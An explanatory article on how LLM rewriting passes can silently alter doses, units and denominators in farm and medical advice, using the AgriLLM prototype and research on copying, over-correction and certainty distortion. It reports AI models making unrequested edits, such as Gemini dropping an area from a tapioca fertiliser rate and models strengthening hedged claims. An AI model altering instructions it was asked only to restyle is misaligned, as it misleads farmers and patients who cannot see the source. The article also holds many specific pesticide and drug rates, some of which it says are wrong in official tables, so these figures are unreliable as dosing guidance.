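# Can an LLM rewriting pass for tone and grammar change numbers and units in safety-critical instructions, and how can one test for it?

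## What a rewriting pass is, and a farm-advice system that used one

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Services that give practical advice, such as to farmers about pesticides or to patients about medicines, can use an LLM at several points. One is a rewriting pass, a final step in which an LLM restates an answer that a person or another program has already written. The pass should improve the answer's tone, grammar or readability without changing its content.

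Most of an answer about a pesticide is ordinary wording that a model can rephrase with little consequence. But the reader will follow a few items to the letter: the name of the chemical, the amount, the unit, and the denominator, meaning the volume of water, area of land or body weight that the amount goes with. Two millilitres of insecticide per litre of water is a very different instruction from two millilitres per acre. A spelling checker changes only the words it flags, whereas an LLM generates the whole text again, including the dose.

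When a farmer asks how to treat insects on a crop, the system first produces a source answer, the text to be rewritten. It then puts the source answer into a prompt (the written instruction that an LLM responds to) with a request such as "make this friendlier", and the LLM returns a new version. The farmer usually sees only the new version.

Operators have sensible reasons for adding a rewriting pass. India's government runs a free telephone service for farmers, the Kisan ("farmer" in Hindi) Call Centres. It opened them in 2004 and renamed the service the Kisan Helpline Centre in 2026, according to the news agency IANS in *Dedicated Kisan Helpline Centre launched to support farmers of three NE states* (2026). Gandhi and Johnson (2017), in *Decision-Oriented Information Systems for Farmers*, found more than 6.1 million live calls in the service's records for 2016–17. They also surveyed 140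 of its phone advisers, who reported that farmers generally understood them but had difficulty with scientific and technical terms. The written records of such calls can be even harder to follow, since many are notes in clipped English with words and units run together, and they can seem cold. A program that fixes grammar and softens tone would be useful to anyone who wants to share them with a wider public.

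Better wording would solve only part of the problem, though. In Gandhi and Johnson's survey, over 70 percent of callers said the advisers understood their questions and answered clearly, but only 57 percent said the answer was useful and solved their problem.

LLMs now restate expert advice in other settings too. To build *MIRAGE* (2025), a set of test questions for agricultural AI, researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to reformat experts' replies and the larger GPT-4.1 to merge in material from web pages the experts had linked to. Merging in material goes further than a rewriting pass, but it carries a similar risk of altering a dose, and the altered dose could then become the test's official answer. Indian Cooperative's *'Bharati AI' Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026) reports that the Indian government is promoting a voice assistant for farmers. Callers who hear a dose have even less to check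 it against than readers do.

### Fidelity and correctness

A rewritten instruction can fail on fidelity, correctness or both. It is faithful if it has the same meaning as the source answer, even if that answer is wrong. It is correct if it agrees with a product label, an official guideline or an expert answer (one that a qualified person gave or approved).

When an agronomist writes the reply and an LLM polishes it, the expert answer and the source answer are the same text. When a program drafts the reply, the two can differ, and a rewriting pass can then faithfully preserve a wrong dose. A model might also replace a wrong dose with the right one, which would make the result correct but unfaithful. This is still a problem, because nobody asked the model to change doses, and a model that corrects one dose may introduce an error in the next.

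The failures that matter most here are silent changes, which alter the meaning but leave the text fluent, raise no software error, and are invisible to a reader who lacks the source answer. A careful reader would question a garbled unit such as "5gmlit" but would have no reason to question a clean "2 ml per acre", even if the rewrite changed the number or unit.

### How AgriLLM worked

*AgriLLM* (Didwania, Seth and colleagues, 2024) describes a research prototype, built from Kisan Call Centre records, that answers farmers' questions automatically. The full dataset holds more than 32 million queries from 2006 to 2023. The team used about 4 million of them, from the state of Tamil Nadu, and set aside 1 percent for validation and another 1 percent for testing. Each record pairs a question with the call-centre adviser's answer, which is the expert answer in this case.

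The records needed cleaning before a model could learn from them. One adviser's note on fertilising bananas ended "zinc sulphate 5gmlit of water", which became "5 grams per litre of water". In a note on rice, "10kg per ac" became "10 kilograms per acre". The team expanded abbreviations throughout. They had no automatic way to separate phrases that ran together, so they looked for recurring word patterns and split the phrases by hand. This cleaning was reasonable, but it involved interpreting units well before any LLM polished the text.

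The team then fine-tuned several fairly small language models on the cleaned pairs, meaning they trained existing models further on these examples. Flan-T5 Base, a Google model, performed best. Its drafts have the same clipped style as the advisers' notes. When asked about "paddy top dressing" (fertiliser for a rice crop that is already growing), it returned a string of products and weights ending in "per acre".

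Didwania and colleagues thought this style suited most of the farmers, whose English consists largely of keywords for fertilisers, crops and techniques. They added the rewriting pass for the minority of young people in farming who have a basic education, and wanted the system to produce both versions. The rewriting model was Google's Gemini (the paper names Gemini Pro in one place and Gemini Flash in another). Its prompt was "Paraphrase and Correct Tone:" followed by the Flan-T5 draft. That draft was therefore the source answer, and Gemini was given neither the farmer's question nor the adviser's answer. The prompt also included no instruction to keep the quantities. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) gives an example of such an instruction, "preserve specific measurements, quantities, and technical terms", in a fact-extraction prompt for the farm-advice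 chatbot Farmer.Chat.

### What the evaluation covered

The team scored the rewritten text with three readability formulas and nothing else. On all three, a higher score means harder text.

| Text | Flesch-Kincaid | Coleman-Liau | Dale-Chall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' answers | 7.87 | 11.17 | 14.89 |
| Flan-T5 drafts | 7.95 | 11.58 | 15.06 |
| Gemini rewrites | 10.08 | 11.52 | 13.37 |

The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade that a reader needs:

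grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Coleman-Liau also estimates a grade, but from counts of characters, words and sentences. Dale-Chall depends largely on how many of the words are familiar. Each formula scores one text at a time, without comparing the rewrite with the source answer, so a rewrite that changed 2 grams to 5 grams would get the same scores as one that kept the 2.

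The results are mixed even as evidence about readability. Gemini's sentences scored about two school grades harder on Flesch-Kincaid but somewhat easier on Dale-Chall. Didwania and colleagues say the Coleman-Liau score rose after the rewrite, but it falls very slightly in their own figures. They describe the overall pattern as a balance of complexity and accessibility, which is a generous interpretation.

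The paper uses two scores to compare the models' drafts with the advisers' answers. BLEU measures how many short runs of words a text shares with a reference text, and BERTScore uses a language model to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. Flan-T5 Base scored 0.555 on BLEU and 0.837 on BERTScore's combined measure. The team computed these scores on drafts that had not gone through Gemini, so they don't show whether Gemini changed a dose. The team did run the readability formulas on rewritten answers from the test set, which should contain about 40,000 answers, 1 percent of 4 million. That was enough to compare quantities before and after the rewriting pass, but the team reported no such comparison.

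In a closing discussion of ethics, Didwania and colleagues call accuracy paramount because wrong recommendations could harm farmers, and they ask for a trial of such systems.

### Mealybugs and tapioca

The paper prints four drafts beside their rewrites as examples of how Gemini improves an answer. Two of the rewrites, about fertiliser for rice and an insect pest of chilli, kept every amount, unit and denominator unchanged, but the other two did not.

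One question was about mealybugs on tuberose, a flower crop. The Flan-T5 draft recommended spraying "profenophos 2 milli litre per acre ephate 1 grams litre of water". Gemini rewrote this as a grammatical sentence that gives the profenophos rate as 2 millilitres per acre and adds "1 gram of ephate per liter of water".

"Ephate" is probably the end of "acephate", a common insecticide. The cleaning step expanded "ac" to "acre", and if it did so inside longer words, it would have split "acephate" into "acre" and "ephate". Flan-T5 would then have learned the broken phrase from its training data and repeated it. The word "per" could have come from the same cleaning rule or from Flan-T5, whose training data included other answers with "per acre". This is an inference from the spelling; the paper does not print the original call record or discuss the word.

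If the inference is right, the rate per acre is also an accident, and both insecticides were meant to be measured per litre of water. *Pest of Cotton*, a crop guide from Tamil Nadu Agricultural University (TNAU), lists profenophos for mealybugs at 2 ml per litre. This supports the inference but doesn't prove it, because cotton is a different crop. At that rate, a farmer who sprays, for example, 200 litres on an acre would need 400 ml of profenophos. At 2 ml per acre, the farmer would use one two-hundredth of that, and the mealybugs would very likely survive.

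Gemini did not cause this error. It kept the draft's amounts and units and added the missing "per" between "1 grams" and "litre of water", which was probably right. The rewrite is almost completely faithful to the draft, but it makes the error harder to notice. A farmer reading the draft can see that something has gone wrong around "acre ephate" and might ring back to ask. The rewrite removes that clue by turning the text into a finished sentence with two products and two rates.

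The other question was about top dressing for tapioca (cassava). The draft was "apply 35 kilograms urea 75 kilograms potashac 90 days after planting". Gemini's version was "Plants require 35 kg urea and 75 kg potash fertilizer 90 days after planting." Gemini dropped the "ac" from "potashac", and its sentence doesn't give an area.

"Potashac" probably meant potash per acre, with the "ac" stuck to the word before it. This is also an inference, but one can check it with arithmetic. For irrigated tapioca at 90 days, TNAU's *Tapioca* recommends 45 kg of nitrogen and 120 kg of potassium per hectare. Fertiliser rates normally count potassium as potash. Urea is about 46 percent nitrogen, and muriate of potash, the usual potassium fertiliser, is about 60 percent potash, so the recommendation comes to roughly 98 kg of urea and 200 kg of muriate of potash per hectare, or 40 kg and 81 kg per acre. The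 draft's 35 and 75 are close to the per-acre figures and little more than a third of the per-hectare ones.

(The tapioca draft is a slight embarrassment for the acephate theory, since a rule that expanded every "ac" would have produced "potashacre". But the team did some of the cleaning by hand, so uneven results are no great surprise.)

Without the area, a farmer has to guess how much land the 35 kg of urea is meant for. Someone with a quarter of an acre who applies all of it uses four times the intended rate, and someone with a full hectare uses about two-fifths of it. A person who knew how the advisers abbreviate could still have worked out the area from the poor draft, but nobody could from the rewrite alone. The rewriting pass introduced this error, which is a silent change in the full sense.

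The mealybug error was there before the rewriting pass, which made it look finished. In the tapioca answer, the rewriting pass removed the last trace of a denominator. Four hand-picked examples from a 2024 prototype cannot give an error rate for the Gemini of that time or for any current model. Still, the paper presents both sentences as successes, even though the people who chose them could compare the draft with the rewrite. Farmers would not have both versions.

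### A dose that changed without any rewriting

Flan-T5 also made errors in its drafts. For calcium deficiency in tomato, the adviser's recorded answer was to spray calcium chloride at 2 grams per litre, but the draft gave 5 grams per litre. For a fungal disease of jamun, a fruit tree, the adviser had recommended the fungicide Dithane at 2 grams per litre, but the draft recommended a different one, carbendazim, at 1 gram. Didwania and colleagues list both errors among the drawbacks of their drafting model. Gemini caused neither. A faithful rewriting pass would have kept the 5 grams while improving the English, so comparing the rewrite with the draft would not have revealed the error.

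In the calcium chloride case, the draft may well be right. TNAU's *Deficiencies and Disorders* recommends a 0.5 percent calcium chloride spray, or 5 grams per litre, three times at fortnightly intervals. The draft matches this advice, but the expert answer gives a weaker spray. The adviser may have had a reason that isn't in the record, or may have made a mistake. An expert answer is good evidence of correctness, but it can be wrong. All the advisers in the survey by Gandhi and Johnson were graduates, most of them in agriculture, but almost three-quarters had no previous work experience, and over 90 percent frequently answered from their own knowledge.

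Official guidelines also need checking. The same TNAU page gives calcium sulphate, applied to the soil at 1 to 2 kg per acre, as an alternative treatment for the tomatoes. Another TNAU page, *Calcium*, has almost the same wording but gives the rate as 1 to 2 kg per square metre. Both versions read well, but an acre is a little over 4,000 square metres, so at most one of the rates can be right.

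## What counts as a changed instruction

A slip like the one between TNAU's two calcium pages is easier to catch by putting each piece of the instruction in its own field and comparing the fields before and after the rewrite. Comparing whole sentences works poorly because a rewriting pass is meant to change them. The completed fields for one instruction make up its dosage record.

### The dosage record

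Researchers have already split prescription directions into separate fields. In *PharmMT*, Li, Lester and colleagues (2022) trained a translation model to turn doctors' shorthand into plain directions for patients, which takes more rewriting than fixing tone. They split one doctor's direction, "2 puffs orally q 4 hrs x90 dys wheeze", into a dosage (2), a form (puffs), a route (by mouth), a frequency (every 4 hours), a duration (90 days) and a reason (wheezing). They kept the drug's name and strength alongside these fields.

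A pesticide instruction can be divided into parts in much the same way. The Central Insecticide Board & Registration Committee's *Major Uses of Pesticides* (2025) lists the uses that the Indian government has approved for each insecticide. For profenofos (spelled "profenophos" in the mealybug answer) on chilli, the rate is 1,000 ml of a 50 percent liquid concentrate per hectare, in 500 litres of water, and the waiting period before harvest is 3 days.

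| Field | What it holds | Inhaler | Chilli spray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | the drug or chemical | albuterol | profenofos |
| Strength | how much active ingredient the product contains | 90 micrograms per puff | 50 percent |
| Amount | the number to measure out | 2 | 1,000 |
| Unit | what that number counts | puffs | ml of product |
| Denominator | what the amount goes with | each use | one hectare |
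| Frequency | how often | every 4 hours | not given |
| Duration | for how long | 90 days | not given |
| Conditions | everything that limits or qualifies the rest | by mouth, for wheezing | in 500 litres of water, for thrips and three other pests, 3 days before harvest |

(The albuterol and its strength come from a separate list of drug names in the paper, where they hold the matching position.)

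Filling in a value that the source leaves blank also changes the instruction. For example, the Indian list gives no spraying interval for profenofos on chilli, so "every ten days" in a rewrite would be an invented interval.

The correct dose depends on the product's strength, which an editor would be most tempted to cut because "18.5% SC" looks like clutter. The Indian list has three chlorantraniliprole products for fruit borer on tomato, and the dose per hectare is 150 ml, 86 g or 50 ml, depending on which one is used. Each dose delivers 30 g of the active ingredient. If a rewrite drops the strength from the instruction for the weakest product, a farmer who has the strongest one will use three times the correct dose.

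The conditions in an instruction, such as the crop it applies to, can matter as much as the numbers. Onions get the same dose of profenofos in the same volume of water as chilli, but the waiting period is 80 days instead of 3. Rewriting "chilli" as "vegetables" would therefore change the instruction even if every number stayed the same.

Software standards for medicine split this field further. HL7, which sets formats for exchanging health records, separates "as needed", route and method from the dose. A 2020 HL7 preview also has separate fields for the maximum a patient may take at one time, in a given period and in a lifetime. HL7's draft of the next version adds conditional rules such as "take this medication if tolerated". Anyone building dosage records for high-risk products would do well to copy at least the separate fields for upper limits.

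An instruction that covers two products needs two records, so that each number stays with its product. *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Liu and Thoma, 2024) includes a regimen from a cancer trial. Patients took 1,000 mg of lapatinib by mouth every day, an hour before or after a meal. They also had infusions of nab-paclitaxel, at 100 mg per square metre of body surface, on days 1, 8 and 15 of a four-week cycle, for at least six cycles. The meal rule applies only to lapatinib, and only the nab-paclitaxel dose depends on body surface. If a rewrite dropped "per square metre", a patient with 1.8 square metres of body surface would get 100 mg per infusion instead of 180 mg. If it replaced the days with "weekly", the patient would get four infusions per cycle instead of three.

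### How an instruction can change

Suppose a source answer reads: "For thrips on chilli, spray profenofos 50% at 2 ml per litre of water and do not harvest within 3 days. Or spray acephate 95% at 1.6 g per litre and do not harvest within 7 days." The figures come from the Indian list, converted here to rates per litre. A rewrite could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Change | What the rewrite might contain |
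|---|---|
| Value replaced | profenofos at 5 ml per litre |
| Unit replaced | acephate at 1.6 mg per litre |
| Denominator lost | "use 2 ml of profenofos" |
| Values swapped between substances | 7 days for profenofos, 3 days for acephate |
| Item omitted | no waiting period for acephate |
| Item added | "repeat every ten days" |
| Name replaced | acetamiprid in place of acephate |
| Limit or condition weakened | "try to avoid harvesting for a few days" |
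| Negation lost | "harvest within 3 days" |

The first three are the easiest to picture, and the tapioca answer was a real case of a lost denominator. Swaps are harder to detect because every number in the source answer is still there, so a count would find none missing. The Indian list seems to contain a swap. It has two sets of entries for a 300 g per litre broflanilide product on chilli. In the first set, thrips need 62–84 ml per hectare and fruit borers 42–62 ml, which agrees with the grams of active ingredient in the next column. In the second set, the grams are the same but the two volumes are swapped.

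Additions can be hard to judge because some are sensible. When Li and colleagues gave their model the direction "1 puff once daily per dr. jones", it produced an instruction to inhale the contents of one capsule with a HandiHaler, a device that the direction didn't mention. The pharmacy's own version was one inhalation a day. The researchers supplied the drug's name and strength along with each direction, so the device may have been a good guess, but it is still an addition that someone has to check.

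Names are easiest to confuse when they look alike or have been shortened. Acephate and acetamiprid are both on the Indian list for thrips on chilli, but the dose is 790 g per hectare for the 95 percent acephate product and 50 to 100 g per hectare for the 20 percent acetamiprid product. A farmer who used acetamiprid at the acephate rate would apply roughly 8 to 16 times the listed dose.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, collects reports of such mix-ups in medicine. ISMP's *List of Error-Prone Abbreviations, Symbols, and Dose Designations* (2024) includes "HCT", which stands for hydrocortisone but people have misread as hydrochlorothiazide, and "MS", which stands for morphine sulfate but people have misread as magnesium sulfate. A rewriting pass that spells out abbreviations also has to choose between these meanings, and once it has written "magnesium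 sulfate", the reader can no longer see that the original was ambiguous.

Weakened limits deserve special attention in a tone rewrite, because the operator has more or less asked for softer wording. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews the wording of pesticide labels. Its *Label Review Manual* (2024) instructs staff to reject "can", "should" and "may" in mandatory directions, which need "must", "will" or "do not". EPA also regards "avoid" as binding, but strongly discourages it because some users read it as advice. It objects to vague words such as "windy", where a label could state a wind speed, and to open-ended lists that begin with "including" or end with "etc.". A rewrite for a friendlier tone could easily introduce any of these wordings.

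Presenting advice as an order, which EPA doesn't want, also counts as a changed instruction. For example, a rewrite that turns "you may repeat the spray" into "repeat the spray" makes an optional treatment mandatory.

Losing or adding a negation changes an instruction. ISMP records that people have mistaken "Na bicarbonate" (sodium bicarbonate) for "no bicarbonate", and "NoAC" (novel oral anticoagulant) for an order to give no anticoagulant.

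### How far off the dose would be

When a rewrite changes a number, unit, denominator or frequency, one can express the error as the ratio of the dose a reader would give after the rewrite to the dose in the source answer. A ratio of 1 means the dose is unchanged.

| Change | Worked case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "per litre" becomes "per acre" | 2 ml instead of 400 ml on an acre, at 200 litres of spray | 1/200 |
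| "per acre" becomes "per hectare" | 400 ml spread over 2.47 acres | 1/2.47 |
| "micrograms" becomes "milligrams" | 50 mg instead of 50 micrograms | 1,000 |
| "5 mg/ml" becomes "5 mg" | a 10 ml vial that really holds 50 mg | 10 |
| "twice a week" becomes "twice a day" | 14 doses a week instead of 2 | 7 |
| "every 4 hours" becomes "four times a day" | 4 doses a day instead of 6 | 2/3 |

The first ratio, which also appeared in the mealybug answer, depends on how many litres a farmer sprays per acre. The 200 litres is an assumption, but it is reasonable for chilli because the Indian list gives 500 litres per hectare, or about 202 litres per acre.

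The second can make a dose too weak or too strong. An acre is smaller than a hectare, so a per-acre dose is too weak for a hectare, and a per-hectare dose is 2.47 times too strong for an acre.

In the vial case, the source answer describes 10 ml of liquid at 5 mg/ml, or 50 mg in total. If a rewrite drops the "/ml", a nurse who needs 5 mg may give the whole vial. Researchers have seen a rewriting model make this error. For most injections, ISMP recommends giving the quantity in the total volume, such as 1 mg per 10 ml, instead of a ratio like 1:10,000.

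Thousandfold errors are familiar in hospitals. ISMP Canada's *List of Dangerous Abbreviations* warns that people can misread "µg" as "mg", and recommends "mcg" for micrograms. Official tables can also be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The Indian list gives the dose of clothianidin granules on okra as "8 - 12", in a column headed grams or millilitres. The granules contain 0.5 percent active ingredient and the farmer needs 40 to 60 g of that ingredient per hectare, so the figure must be in kilograms.

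The weekly case comes from ISMP's warning about "BIW", which doctors use to mean "twice a week" but people have misread as "twice a day".

Ratios below 1 can also be unsafe. Li and colleagues note that too little of a medicine often leads to poorer health, while too much can kill. The EPA allows pesticide labels to set a binding minimum rate when a lower rate might breed resistant pests or fail to work. A farmer who sprays one two-hundredth of the dose has also put in a day's labour and may lose the crop.

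A bigger ratio also doesn't always mean a bigger danger to the reader, because some errors are too absurd to follow. Liu and Thoma show an altered test statement in which 1,000 mg of lapatinib has become 1,000 g, a kilogram, which nobody would swallow. A dose that is 2.47 times too strong or a third too low looks normal, so it is more likely to go unnoticed.

Some changes can't be expressed as a ratio. A rewrite can keep the amount correct but replace the chemical, or omit the 80-day wait between spraying onions and harvesting them. A record of changes therefore needs the type of change as well as the ratio.

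### Differences that do no harm, and some that might

Two wordings are equivalent if a reader who followed either one would use the same substance in the same amount, at the same times and within the same limits. "Two millilitres" and "2 ml" are equivalent, and so are "sprinkle" and "scatter" for granules. The number can also change without changing the instruction. In *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, a competition in which programs judged statements against reports of clinical trials, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024) counted "2 weeks" as keeping the meaning for a treatment that lasts 14 days, and "3 hours" as altering it.

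By the same reasoning, 6 weeks and 42 days are equivalent. Months don't convert as exactly. Liu and Thoma, who entered the competition, found that some of the supposedly harmless conversions were inexact, such as 9 months into 36 weeks, when nine months is about 39 weeks. Their model often rejected these statements, which the competition scored as a mistake, but rejecting them would have been correct for a course of treatment. Changing six months to 180 days loses one to four days, which is trivial for most courses of tablets but unacceptable for a legal waiting period.

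"Bid" is a Latin abbreviation for "twice a day", so replacing one with the other doesn't change the instruction. Li and colleagues included that replacement among more than 300 rules for cleaning up prescriptions. Another of their rules turns "1 1/2" into "1.5", which keeps the value, but neither form is ideal. ISMP has reports of "1/2 tablet" being read as 1 or 2 tablets, and it also discourages decimals such as "1.5 tablets". It prefers words, as in "half tablet".

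A rewrite can also add or remove a zero without changing the dose. "1.0 mg" equals "1 mg", but a reader who misses the decimal point sees 10 mg, and one who misses the point in ".5 mg" sees 5 mg. Changing "1.0 mg" to "1 mg" or ".5 mg" to "0.5 mg" therefore makes the text safer, and the reverse changes make it more dangerous. It makes sense to record the dangerous changes separately, as equal in value but unsafe in format. In a laboratory result, however, a final zero can show how precise the result is, and cutting it removes that information. The Joint Commission's *Official "Do Not Use" List*, which applies to American hospitals, allows the zero in such cases.

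"Every 12 hours" and "twice a day" give the same daily total, but a patient could take a twice-daily tablet at 8 a.m. and 2 p.m., which leaves gaps of 6 and 18 hours. HL7 Austria's *ELGA e-Medikation (R4)*, a specification for electronic medication records, lists "Every 8 hours" and "Three times a day" as different examples of a schedule. How much the spacing matters depends on the drug, and that judgment should not be left to a rewriting pass. Replacing the exact interval with the looser phrase should count as a weakened condition unless a clinician has approved the change for that drug.

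Someone who knows the product should fix the rounding tolerance in advance. The acephate rate in the example above is really 1.58 g per litre, and writing 1.6 raises it by about 1 percent, which is too little for a farmer to measure. But if 1.58 were a legal maximum, 1.6 would exceed it, so a rewrite should never round a maximum up or a minimum down.

Replacing a range with its midpoint changes the instruction, though it does less damage than it might seem to. The Indian list gives 50 to 100 g of acetamiprid per hectare for thrips on chilli. A farmer who reads "75 g" will stay within the approved dose, but the rewrite has removed the room the adviser left for a light or heavy infestation. More is lost when an instruction combines two ranges. For bollworm on cotton, the list gives 1,500 to 2,000 ml of profenofos in 500 to 1,000 litres of water, which allows anything from 1.5 to 4 ml per litre.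 The two midpoints give about 2.3 ml per litre.

Replacing a brand name with the active ingredient is fine only if the rewrite also gives the strength. Dithane, the fungicide in the jamun answer, is a brand of mancozeb, so "mancozeb" names the right chemical. But a brand name also identifies a particular formulation, and one chemical can come in several strengths with different doses, as the tomato products show. A farmer may also know the product only by the name on the packet. Giving both names avoids the problem.

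Correct unit conversions are the hardest changes to classify. A rewrite could correctly convert 2 ml to 0.068 US fluid ounces, but a farmer with a measuring cap marked in millilitres couldn't use the new figure. EPA asks for units that people can easily measure and gives "2.678 ounces" per gallon as an example of what to reject. It also reports that writing "oz." instead of "fl. oz." for a liquid is one of the most frequent label errors, so converting to ounces creates another opportunity for error.

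Changing a dose to a more familiar unit can make an instruction less safe even when the conversion is accurate. A teaspoon is close enough to 5 ml, and "one teaspoon" sounds more natural in a note to a parent. But ISMP recommends metric units for liquid medicines, partly because people confuse "tsp" with "tbsp". A tablespoon holds three times as much, so the change makes a threefold overdose more likely. Changing teaspoons to millilitres follows ISMP's advice, but a parent who has only a spoon can't measure the dose.

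A correct conversion keeps the dose the same but can still be a fault in the delivered answer. If the reader's measuring tool uses the original unit, the reader has to convert the figure back and may get it wrong. Counting this as a wrong dose in a test would be misleading, so it belongs with the unsafe formats. In a working system, the simplest policy is to keep the original unit and, where a second one would help, add it in parentheses, as EPA allows for metric units on American labels. The added figure also needs checking.

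## Why a model asked only to fix tone can change a quantity

An LLM asked only for a friendlier tone can still change a unit or drop a denominator because, unlike a spelling checker, it normally writes the whole answer again. It works in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. It uses the prompt and the source answer to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process until the text is finished.

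The model generates a dose the same way it generates the rest of the text. If the source answer contains "2 ml per litre", the "2" in the rewrite is a newly predicted token. It will probably be right, because the source answer makes "2" by far the most likely choice, but nothing guarantees it. Some grammar programs instead produce only a list of edits, so a number stays the same unless an edit changes it.

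Researchers have shown that models make unrequested edits and change how certain a statement sounds when they correct or paraphrase text. Most of the other explanations below rest on evidence from different tasks, so they are plausible but unproven causes of a changed dose.

### How a model copies a number

A model could copy text by keeping track of its position or by matching context. To match context, it searches the source for the last few tokens it wrote and adds whatever comes next there. This becomes unreliable when the same phrase appears twice. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that LLMs mix the two methods. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy long strings of two symbols and lists of 200 to 500 measurements. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer or more repetitive, often to well below 50 percent.

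The chilli instruction in the previous section contains "do not harvest within" twice, followed once by 3 days and once by 7. If the model matches the wrong context when copying a number, it could swap the two waiting periods. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) includes a faulty paraphrase with a similar swap, in which 1,700,000 net jobs created in Europe in 1998 became 1,998,000 jobs in the year 1700.

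But Wen and colleagues deliberately chose long, repetitive inputs, and a dose instruction is short. Models usually copy short numbers correctly. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) counted copying errors in answers to maths problems with increasingly large numbers and found none in 300 sampled answers from GPT-4o. The worst model, Qwen 2.5 7B, made no copying errors at the lowest of the three levels checked and four per hundred answers at the highest.

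Small error rates still matter to a large service. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, give a simple formula. If each token has a probability ε of being wrong, the chance of getting all T tokens right is about (1 − ε)^T. The same reasoning works for whole quantities. Suppose a model miscopies one quantity in 10,000 and each answer contains six. Then 99.94 percent of answers will be intact, but a service that sends out 100,000 of them will deliver about 60 with a changed quantity. (The error rate is only an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic.)

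Haque and colleagues asked 11 models to copy long decimals into computer code. With 100 decimals, Llama 3.3 70B copied 99.67 percent of the numbers correctly on average, yet a third of its runs had at least one number missing or altered. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, made no errors at that length, but no model ever copied a list of 300 without an error.

A miscopied number can look normal. The digit-recall tests in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) used a set-up that made the models' scores more like human ones. In these tests, 87 percent of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55 percent of people's. Often the models got only one or two digits in the middle wrong.

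### Edits that nobody asked for

Grammar correction is closer to a rewriting pass than list copying is. In its strict form, called minimal-edit correction, a program should fix clear errors and leave the rest unchanged. LLMs tend to rewrite correct passages too, which researchers call over-correction.

Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models on sentences by learners of English. Their plain prompt told the model to fix all grammatical and spelling errors and to return the text unchanged if there were none. They measured precision, the share of a model's edits that match those in a human-corrected version. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 53 percent, so nearly half of its edits had no match. Its precision rose to 74 percent when they added stricter rules, examples and a list of permitted edits, and submitted 15 sentences at a time. Refining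 the prompt further raised it to 82 percent.

An unmatched edit can be harmless. Karpo and Chernodub describe typical over-corrections as swapped synonyms, polished style and rephrased clauses. Most of these would do no harm in an essay, but in a dose instruction the rephrased clause may contain the denominator or the waiting period. A tone prompt also calls for more rephrasing than a grammar prompt, so these figures may understate how much wording a tone pass changes.

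*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) attributes over-correction to how models learn. They first learn to predict likely text, then go through instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. Both stages favour fluent writing, and the most fluent version of a sentence may not be the closest to the original.

Such edits can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars. One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku, told to fix only grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready but deleted "perhaps". The new reason contradicts the conclusion, but a hurried reader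 could miss this because the sentence is fluent.

The models in that experiment also received an expert's advice on improving each essay, which may have encouraged them to go beyond grammar. The main measure was a numerical summary of each essay's meaning, and such summaries can change with style as well as content. The study is therefore good evidence that a grammar edit can change a claim, but it doesn't measure how often one changes a dose.

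### When "may" becomes "is"

The lost "perhaps" is an example of certainty distortion, the term Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *From 'May' to 'Is'* for a rewrite that expresses more or less confidence than its source. They tested five models on 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. One report offered chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on a chest X-ray, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

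| Task, one sentence at a time | Rewrites with changed certainty, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5–64.0% |
| Rewrite a scientific finding as news | 44.3–75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3–38.3% |
| Simplify a radiology sentence for a patient | 12.5–26.8% |

Most of the models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. Llama 3.3 70B, however, weakened the radiology sentences more often than it strengthened them. Even a larger model, Claude Opus 4.7, changed the certainty of 27.4 percent of the radiology sentences it paraphrased. Changes accumulated with repeated rewriting. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened about 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five.

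These rates depend on another model, GPT-5.4 mini, which judged whether the source or the rewrite sounded more certain. Belem and colleagues compared its judgments with those of 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. Its judgments were closer to the human average than a typical person's were, but the people agreed only weakly with one another. On whole radiology reports, which are closer to a complete advice answer, the rewriting models changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 percent of the sentences. The researchers call the whole-document results initial evidence because they have not validated that version of the measure against human judgments.

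Dose limits depend on similar small words. If a rewrite turns "take up to four tablets a day" into "take four tablets a day", the number is unchanged but the maximum has become the recommended dose. "May", "if needed" and "at most" are as easy to lose, because the sentence reads well without them. Belem and colleagues studied doubt about findings, not dose limits, so applying their result to "up to" is an inference. A request for a gentler tone could also have the opposite effect and weaken a limit.

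Belem and colleagues did not establish why models strengthen claims. They found no meaningful correlation between whether a model already supports a claim and whether it strengthens it. They suggest that models may have learned the conventions of confident science journalism, or that training on human preferences may reward decisive answers. Instructions to preserve meaning and certainty reduced the distortion in scientific paraphrases from 50.6 to 40.1 percent.

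### Repairing a garbled answer

If the source answer contains errors, correcting its grammar can require guessing what the writer meant. In the tapioca answer, Gemini could have left "potashac" alone, expanded "ac" to "per acre", or deleted "ac" as a typing error. It deleted "ac", so the quantity was no longer given per acre.

LLMs are good at repairing typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies parts of models that recover a misspelled word from the words around it. This works well for "fertlizer", which has only one sensible reading, but is less reliable for a garbled unit, since "per litre" and "per acre" may both fit the sentence.

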